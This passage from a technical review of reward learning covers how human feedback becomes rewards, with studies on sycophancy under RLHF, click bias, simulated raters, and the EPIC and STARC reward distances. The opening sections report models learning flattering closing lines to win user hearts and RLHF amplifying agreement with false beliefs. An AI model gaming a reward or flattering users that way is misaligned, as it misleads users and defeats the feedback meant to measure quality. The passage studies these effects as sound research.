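In a live test, the version with a weight of 0.1 received 9.7% more hearts than the version with none, and the version with 0.3 received 28% more. Their tone became more positive and bubbly, and they learned to attract hearts with closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" But helpfulness scores fell, more so at the higher weight, and safety scores fell by a similar amount in both. The paper's introduction describes helpfulness and safety as maintained, which somewhat overstates these results.

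Only the weight on hearts changed, so the experiment is good evidence that adding user reactions can change a model's behaviour. It didn't measure whether the model agreed with users' false beliefs, so it can't settle what happened to GPT-4o.

The heart predictor had looked reliable beforehand. Across ten earlier models that hadn't trained on it, its average score correlated at 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts. It ranked those models well because none of them had learned to say goodbye to get hearts.

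### When training amplifies agreement

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when a reward makes a model more sycophantic, which here means agreeing more often with a user's false belief. Under a KL penalty, this happens for a given false belief exactly when the factor exp(r/β) in the best policy is larger, on average, for answers that agree with the belief than for answers that correct it.

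Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, and agreement earns one extra point of reward. With β = 1, the best policy agrees 54% of the time. If the model never agreed to begin with, the best policy would never agree either.

Average scores reliably predict whether a behaviour will become more or less common only when training is gentle. Suppose every correcting answer scores 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth scores 5. Agreeing answers then average only 0.5, and under gentle training (β = 10) the rate of agreement falls slightly, from 30% to 29%. But with β = 1 it rises from 30% to 71%, because the few high-scoring agreeing answers become much more common. Testing a new reward with gentle training can therefore give the wrong prediction for stronger training.

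Shapira and colleagues trace the extra points to raters who favour answers that agree with the user. In their experiments, agreement often received the higher reward. They derive a penalty on agreement that stops it from increasing while otherwise changing the trained policy as little as possible. They also note that earlier evidence on sycophancy is mostly observational and often can't separate the effect of the reward from that of the training algorithm.

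Clicks are also biased by when people press the button. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chatbots in public use, found that users often give the thumbs-up to a chatbot's final answer and not to the useful clarifying question that came before it. A model trained to predict clicks therefore preferred long answers over clarifying questions. Users also tended to click at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, much as the robot's owner in the first example pressed her button while the robot was driving back to its dock. And because the ratio of positive to negative labels varied between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, the model could predict clicks by recognising the type of request without judging the answer. After a failed experiment, the developers stopped using predicted clicks as a direct reward for reinforcement learning and kept them as one of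 several scores for ranking candidate answers.

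## How to test whether a conversion matters

Several of the comparisons described so far, including those in the DeepMind study and PURE, changed more than the conversion rule. A test that isolates the rule takes five steps:

1. Freeze the raw feedback.
2. Change one conversion rule.
3. Fit the reward again under each rule, several times.
4. Train several new policies on each fitted reward.
5. Judge the policies by a measure that none of the rules defines.

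### What each step controls for

Testing every conversion rule on the same recorded feedback gives each rule the same evidence. If people instead give feedback while the agent learns, each rule changes how the agent behaves, and the feedback changes too because people respond to the behavior they see, as Knox and Stone's trainers did. The record also has to include people's original answers. If it keeps only "good" or "bad" from a 0-to-10 rating, nobody can later test a rule that uses the numbers.

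A frozen log can't capture how a rule affects people in a live system. An engineer who plans to collect feedback during training therefore needs a second experiment that randomly assigns trainers to rules.

Isolating the effect of the conversion rule is hard because other settings may suit one rule better than another. With a fixed KL penalty, for example, a rule can perform better just because the size of its rewards suits that penalty. Tuning the penalty equally carefully for each rule removes that advantage.

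Repeated fits and repeated training runs deal with luck at two levels. Suppose that scores vary with a standard deviation of 10 from one fitted reward to the next, and by another 10 between policies trained on the same reward. With ten fitted rewards and five policies on each, the average score for a rule has a standard error of

√(10²/10 + 10²/50) ≈ 3.5

With one fitted reward and fifty policies, the standard error is √(10² + 10²/50), or about 10.1. Both designs use fifty policies, but a researcher who fits only one reward can easily mistake a lucky fit for a good rule.

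It also helps to include a change that should make no difference, such as doubling every reward when there is no KL penalty. If the policies differ noticeably after that change, the cause is chance or the training algorithm. Equally large differences between the conversion rules being tested are then weak evidence that the choice of rule matters.

The outside measure is necessary because training raises whatever reward a rule defines, even if accuracy falls. Accuracy did fall when Fan and colleagues trained on the mean step score. The outside measure could be a task score, a check of final answers or people's blind judgements of the finished behaviour. But the measure can still favour one of the rules. Kazantzidis and colleagues, for instance, scored driving with the same values, +10 and −1, that their rule for step labels used.

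### Simulated raters with a known reward

People are slow and expensive to consult, and nobody knows the exact reward they have in mind. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, replaced them with programs that compare clips using a known reward. The basic program chooses clip 1 over clip 2 with probability

logistic(β × (weighted total of clip 1 − weighted total of clip 2))

Here β measures how consistently the simulated teacher chooses. The weighted total multiplies each step's true reward by γ once for every step between that step and the end of the clip, so a γ below 1 makes the teacher give more weight to later steps. Lee and colleagues built six teachers, one that chooses perfectly and five that each depart from perfect choice in one way.

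| Teacher | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Oracle | always chooses the clip with the higher total reward |
| Stoc | chooses at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities (β = 1) |
| Mistake | gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
| Skip | gives no answer if both clips have a low total |
| Equal | declares a tie if the totals are close |
| Myopic | gives more weight to the end of the clip (γ = 0.9) |

B-Pref tested two learning methods on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs each. Each agent's score was its return divided by that of an agent trained on the true reward. PrefPPO was a version of Christiano and colleagues' method with a newer training algorithm. PEBBLE recalculates the rewards of all the agent's past experience whenever the reward model changes. PEBBLE did better in most cases. Both methods did fairly well when the answers were correct but often did poorly with the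 Mistake and Stoc teachers.

Lee and colleagues found that on the four-legged walking task, the Equal and Skip teachers were more useful than the Oracle, even though the Oracle never made an error. Recording a firm preference between two nearly equal clips can therefore do harm even if the preference is correct. They also tried label smoothing, a conversion rule that replaces labels of 0 and 1 with less extreme numbers, and found that it didn't help with wrong answers.

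Even a simulated tie requires a rule. *RIME* (2024), which reuses some of these teachers, declares a tie when two clips' totals differ by less than

(clip length / episode length) × agent's average return × 0.1

For clips of 50 steps from episodes of 1,000 steps, the threshold is 0.5 when the agent averages 100 points and 4 when it averages 800. So the same two clips can produce a preference early in training and a tie later.

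These teachers all judge a clip by the sum of its true rewards, and the reward models they train are built on the same assumption, which gives the partial-return rule an advantage over the regret rule. If two clips lose the same number of points but one ends nearer the goal, the Equal teacher calls them a tie and the Stoc teacher picks one at random, while the regret rule predicts a preference for the clip that ends nearer. A benchmark built on these teachers would count that prediction as a mistake, although Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted real people's choices better. A teacher that judged by regret would give the regret rule the advantage instead.

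A fairer experiment tests every conversion rule with every kind of simulated teacher, as Knox and colleagues did for partial return and regret. This shows how badly each rule does when its assumption about the teacher is wrong, but only data from people can show which assumption is closer to the truth.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Training a policy under every conversion rule takes a lot of compute, and a policy can perform well even when its learned reward is wrong. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and an agent that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent goes to A, as the user wants. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's least preferred state.

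Their alternative, called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), compares the rewards directly. It first puts each reward R into a standard form:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters S, A and S′ stand for independent random draws of a state, an action and another state. This form removes potential-based shaping. If shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the first term, the average reward for leaving s′ takes away γΦ(s′), the average reward for leaving s gives back Φ(s), and the remaining terms cancel. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen set of transitions:

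distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change the distance.

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC on a maze in which an agent must get round a wall. They measured each reward's distance from the true one, first using transitions from an agent moving at random, then using a mix of random and expert behaviour. They also trained new agents on each reward, both in the original maze and with the wall moved. Returns closer to zero are better.

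| Reward | Distance, random | Distance, mixture | Return | Return, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Fitted to true reward values | 0.04 | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Fitted to comparisons | 0.07 | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Inferred from demonstrations, using states only | 0.57 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Inferred from demonstrations, using states and actions | 0.78 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
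| "Mirage" | 0.02 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The distance between reward functions predicted performance well except for Mirage, a reward that Gleave and colleagues designed to defeat the method. Mirage matches the true reward everywhere except near one spot behind the wall, where it gives a higher reward than the real goal. An agent moving at random rarely gets there, so the distance computed from its transitions does not capture the difference. The transitions used to compute the distance have to include places a trained agent could reach, even if no recording includes them.

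There is also a guarantee. The return lost by optimising the wrong reward is at most

16K × size of the true reward × distance / (1 − γ)

where K is larger when the best policies often make transitions that the comparison rarely samples. At γ = 0.99 the factor in front of the distance is at least 1,600 times the size of the reward if K is 1 or more, so even a small distance may promise little.

EPIC draws s and S′ independently, so it evaluates a reward model on impossible moves, such as jumping across the maze. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned reward is unreliable on such moves because it wasn't trained on them.

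Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, use only moves that can happen. One version of their standard form is

C(s, a) = average over the next states S′ that a can lead to of [R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

where V is the expected return of some fixed policy under R. Besides shaping, this removes differences in how a reward depends on the next state, provided the average for each action stays the same. STARC then divides each standardised reward by its overall size and measures the distance between the two. The result is 0 exactly when both rewards rank all policies in the same order.

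A small STARC distance guarantees that optimising one reward instead of the other can lose only a small share of the gap between the best and worst policies' returns. A large distance guarantees that some choice between policies loses a large share. EPIC's guarantee depends on the size of the reward values, which heavy shaping can inflate without changing that gap. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the return lost had a correlation of 0.78 with EPIC's distance and 0.86 with the comparable version of STARC.

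In a continuous robot-arm task, STARC estimated the distance between a reward and a shaped copy of it at 0.90, although the true distance is 0. The estimated distance was 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negated reward. Skalse and colleagues attribute the error to sampling noise, which always increases the estimate, so only the order of the distances is informative in such tasks. A STARC distance also applies to only one environment, while EPIC is meant to hold across environments with different dynamics.

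### A distance of zero between opposite goals

EPIC ignores a constant added to every reward, because its standard form turns a constant c into c + γc − c − γc, which is 0. Gleave and colleagues justify this for discounted tasks that never end, and *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) likewise lists constant shifts among the changes that preserve the best policy. Their justification does not cover the many tasks that do end.

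In this example, the agent can either continue or finish at each step. Reward A gives −1 for continuing and 9 for finishing. Reward B is 2 points higher on every step. With γ = 0.99, the returns are as follows.

| | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Finish at once | 9 | 11 |
| Never finish | −100 | 100 |

Rewards A and B differ only by a constant, so their EPIC distance is 0, even though an agent trained on A should finish at once and one trained on B should never finish. If the engineer also adds the constant to imaginary steps after the episode ends, their STARC distance is also 0.

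Both calculations have to include the end of the task as a state that gives zero reward forever under both A and B. The rewards then differ by 2 before the end and by 0 after it, so the difference is no longer constant. If the two states are weighted equally, and so are the three possible transitions (continuing, finishing and staying finished), EPIC gives a distance of 0.17. STARC, scaled to run from 0 to 1, gives 1, because every policy that is better under A is worse under B. So when a rule can change the constant and episodes can end at different times, an engineer who gets a distance near zero should check how the calculation handles endings.

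### Training new agents on a finished reward

Gleave and colleagues inferred two rewards from demonstrations in a maze, learning each one alongside a policy. Those policies scored −5.4 and −5.1, about as well as an agent trained on the true reward, but new agents trained on the finished rewards scored −27.3 and −30.7. Someone who tested only the original policies would have judged both rewards acceptable.

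In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied this problem for rewards learned from comparisons. They let an agent and its reward model learn together, using comparisons from simulated raters. They then froze the reward model, trained new agents on it from scratch, and judged all the agents by the true reward.

On the HalfCheetah running task, the researchers varied how long the original agent trained between rounds of comparisons, from 1 million steps in total to 8 million, while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five new agents on each reward. When the original agents trained longer, they performed better, but the new agents performed worse. This is probably because a well-trained agent produces mostly good clips, so the reward model is trained on few examples of the clumsy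 behaviour that every new agent starts with. The effect didn't appear in their small grid tasks.

The conversion rule did make a difference in one grid task, where the agent earned reward for staying in one of two connected rooms. Researchers took the reward either from a single model or by rescaling and then averaging the outputs of five. The original agents did equally well under both rules. With a single model, some new agents did much better than the original and almost as many did much worse, with some earning close to nothing. With the average of five, every new agent did at least as well as the original.

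The original agents had spent little time in the other room, so the data barely constrained the room's reward, and a single model sometimes gave it a high value by chance. Averaging five models reduced these chance errors. Someone who compared only the original agents would have concluded that using one model or five made no difference.

*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a similar gap in another grid world, where a reward model closely matched the true reward on its training transitions but would have led an agent towards an object that destroyed the goal.

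Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the engineer needs. An engineer who wants one policy for one unchanging environment can keep the original agent and discard the reward, but one who plans to train a larger model or a later version on the same reward needs the test with new agents.

Some recent robustness tests don't test the conversion. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) starts from a flawed reward, corrects it with human feedback, and trains new policies on the result. These policies performed close to the best possible level in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic, but in glucose monitoring performance deteriorated when training ran much longer than it had during the repair. The conversion rule stayed fixed, so these experiments test whether a finished reward still works with new starting points and longer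 training.

A test that only rewords or damages the inputs can't show what an agent would have learned from a different conversion of the same labels. Zheng's *StrictPRMBench* tests the inputs by deleting steps from solutions, and separately tests the conversion by replacing the product of the step scores with their geometric mean. But it covers only selection, which can hide differences that appear in training.

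### When a small error in the rule stays small

Most of the theory about small errors concerns rewards inferred from demonstrations. An engineer assumes a model of how a person's reward leads to her actions, then uses it to infer the reward from the actions. The assumed model serves as a conversion rule, so the results suggest what can go wrong with labels, but they don't prove anything about labels directly.

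Hong and colleagues illustrate their adversarial worst case with a single recorded action, a number between 0 and 1. The person is a billion times more likely than the model assumes to choose a number in a tiny interval around it, but only if her reward has a particular extreme form. The interval can be so narrow that her overall behaviour hardly differs from the model's predictions. Because the only recorded action falls inside the interval, the engineer infers the wrong reward.

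Their reassuring result requires the person's behaviour and the assumed model to be strongly log-concave in the reward's parameters. This means that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of those parameters, curves downwards everywhere at a rate of at least c. The expected squared error in the parameters is then at most

(2/c) × average KL divergence between the person's behaviour and the model

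The condition rules out reversals. For example, if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, raising the reward for chocolate must not make her switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task that breaks the condition, and warn that an engineer who relies on the bound on that task could end up with a very bad reward without knowing it.

The bound can also be too loose to use. For a person who discounts differently from the model, they show that the divergence is at most

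2 × number of actions × largest reward × difference in discount factors / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂))

With four actions, rewards up to 1 and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.95, that is 80. For comparison, a model that gave probability 1/1000 to something the person always did would have a divergence of only 6.9.

Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that any error in the assumed discount factor, however small, can put the inferred reward at a STARC distance of 0.5 or more from the true one, on a scale from 0 to 1.

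Because of shaping, a small error in the assumed discount factor can cause a large error in the inferred reward. Suppose a person plans with a discount factor of 0.99 and the engineer assumes 0.98. Adding the shaping term 0.99Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the person's reward wouldn't change her behavior, so the engineer would infer the same reward with or without it. But at a discount factor of 0.98, only 0.98Φ(s′) − Φ(s) is sure to leave behavior unchanged, and the remaining 0.01Φ(s′) can affect it. If Φ reaches 1,000, this remainder adds up to 10 points per step and can outweigh the rest of the reward. The two possible true rewards are then far apart, and the inferred reward can't be close to both.

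The same result provably holds for any error in the assumed dynamics of the environment. An error in the assumed temperature, which sets how consistently a person picks the better action, does not have this effect because it changes only the scale of the reward. Similarly, when rewards are learned from comparisons, a wrong assumption about how consistently people choose does not change the ranking of policies. It still matters under a KL penalty, where the reward's scale affects what the agent learns.

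The two papers disagree partly because they measure error differently. Hong and colleagues use the numerical distance between the rewards' parameters. Skalse and Abate object that a tiny reward and its negative are numerically close but rank policies in opposite orders. Hong and colleagues also assume that the data determine a unique reward, which removes the ambiguity that the shaping argument depends on. Skalse and Abate's guarantee, by contrast, has to cover every possible reward, including ones with enormous hidden potentials that perhaps no real person has. They accept that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of their results, but this is safe only if we know that the true reward is among those that remain.

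Simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021) suggest that an ordinary mismatch between the model and the person can matter too. The inferred reward was much less accurate when every simulated person was modeled as noisy but far-sighted, the standard assumption, than when the model matched the person's actual bias. In one grid example, a short-sighted person walks to the lower of two rewards because she can't see far enough ahead to notice the upper one. Under the standard model, her choice implies that the lower reward is worth nearly as much as the upper one, or more.

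### Near-certain preferences

For comparisons, Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, analyse the Bradley-Terry model itself. Solving its formula for the difference between two scores gives

R(A) − R(B) = ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the probability of preferring A to B. Moving p from 0.50 to 0.51 raises the difference by 0.04. Moving it from 0.98 to 0.99 raises the difference from 3.89 to 4.60, or by 0.70 before rounding, which is about 18 times as much. If 100 people compare A with B, a single changed answer is enough to cause that shift. If all 100 choose A, the best-fitting difference is infinite, and the actual score depends on when the engineer stops training or how strongly she penalises large scores.

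Such a shift also affects comparisons that nobody made. Suppose people prefer A to C 98% of the time and C to B 2% of the time. The two differences cancel, so the model predicts an even split between A and B. If the first figure rises to 99%, the model predicts that people will prefer A to B 67% of the time.

Xu and Kankanhalli give a more extreme case. Two reward models train on the same data, in which A beats C 99% of the time and C beats B 2% of the time. One learns a 99.99% chance that A beats C, and the other learns 98.01%. Their formula gives a 99.5% chance of preferring A to B under the first model and 50% under the second. (The paper prints 96% for the first, but the conclusion is the same.) Both models fit the data almost equally well, yet only one favours A over B.

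According to their formula for the size of the sensitive region, if every combination of the two known probabilities were equally likely, the prediction for A and B would change more than twice as fast as the first probability in 7.4% of cases, and more than ten times as fast in 0.3%. Real datasets can contain many more such cases, because people often agree almost unanimously that one answer is better.

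A conversion rule can move the region where scores are most sensitive to small changes in feedback without removing it. Christiano and colleagues allow for random answers, which caps every predicted probability at 95%, so the score difference becomes infinite when the observed share of choices reaches 95% instead of 100%. Raising that share from 93% to 94% increases the score difference from 3.78 to 4.49, compared with 2.59 to 2.75 under the plain Bradley-Terry model.
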